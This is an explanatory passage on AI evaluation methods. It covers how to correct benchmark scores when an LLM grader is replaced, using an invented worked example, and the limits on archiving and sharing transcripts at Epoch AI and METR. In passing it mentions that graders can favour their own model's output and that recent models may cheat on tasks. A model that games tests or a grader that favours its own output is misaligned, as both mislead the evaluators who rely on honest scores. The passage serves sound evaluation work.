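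### Checking a new grader

When a language model does the grading, its developer may withdraw it, and the replacement may judge the same work differently. An evaluator can measure this with a fixed sample of old attempts that people have graded. From the sample, the evaluator estimates two rates for each grader:

a = the share of correct attempts that it passes

b = the share of incorrect attempts that it passes

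If a model truly succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the grader will report

q = a × p + b × (1 − p)

In this invented example, the old grader passes 95% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work. The new one passes 97% and 15%.

| | True success rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Newer model | 60% | 59% | 64% |

The newer model leads by 18 points under the old grader and 16 under the new one. If the evaluator changed graders between the two models, the published gain would be 23 points. The evaluator could regrade the older model's stored attempts with the new grader, or estimate both true rates from

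p = (q − b) / (a − b)

The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 incorrect attempts, the estimate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which could shift the newer model's corrected score by about 3 points. With 400, the margin would be half as wide.

The people who grade the sample can follow the two-reviewer rule from the quarterly coding test, and they should write down their reasons. The team shouldn't use the sample to adjust the new grader's prompt, because the grader would then look better on the sample than on other work. The team should also estimate a and b separately for different kinds of model, because graders can favour their own output, as the data science experiment showed. If they do, a single correction for all models would be wrong.

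If the old grader's verdicts are in the archive, the evaluator can also run the new grader on every stored attempt and have people read the cases where the two disagree. This finds rare problems that the sample misses, though not mistakes that both graders make. Each round also needs some newly graded attempts from recent models, because these models may fail or cheat in ways that the old sample doesn't contain.

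### Limits on keeping and sharing records

Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for each question. Its public log viewer shows these along with token counts and how each answer was scored, so readers can check individual grades without asking for the data. Epoch AI requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA first, to keep bots from collecting the questions for training data.

Epoch AI doesn't show its logs for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because of a copyright question. For FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it shows only the model's work on ten public questions.

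METR faces a similar restriction with the roughly 85% of its tasks that are private. A full transcript contains the task's instructions and often a solution, so publishing it would reveal the task. Outsiders can use the public table of outcomes to find a mistake like the regularization penalty, but not to find a faulty grader on a private task.

The companies that host open-weight models for METR keep no data from these tasks, so they can't replace a transcript that METR loses. METR therefore needs its own backup. An evaluator in this position could deposit an encrypted copy with another institution.

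Developers' confidentiality rules can also limit what evaluators archive. A company may hide a model's private reasoning, in which case even a complete log won't explain some of the model's actions. It may also give evaluators early access on condition that they delete the outputs afterwards. Evaluators should negotiate retention before testing starts and ask to keep at least the verdicts, token counts and reasons for manual decisions. If they have to delete the transcripts, they can have a second reviewer check the doubtful cases first. They can also keep a list of the deleted files so that a successor doesn't waste time looking for them.
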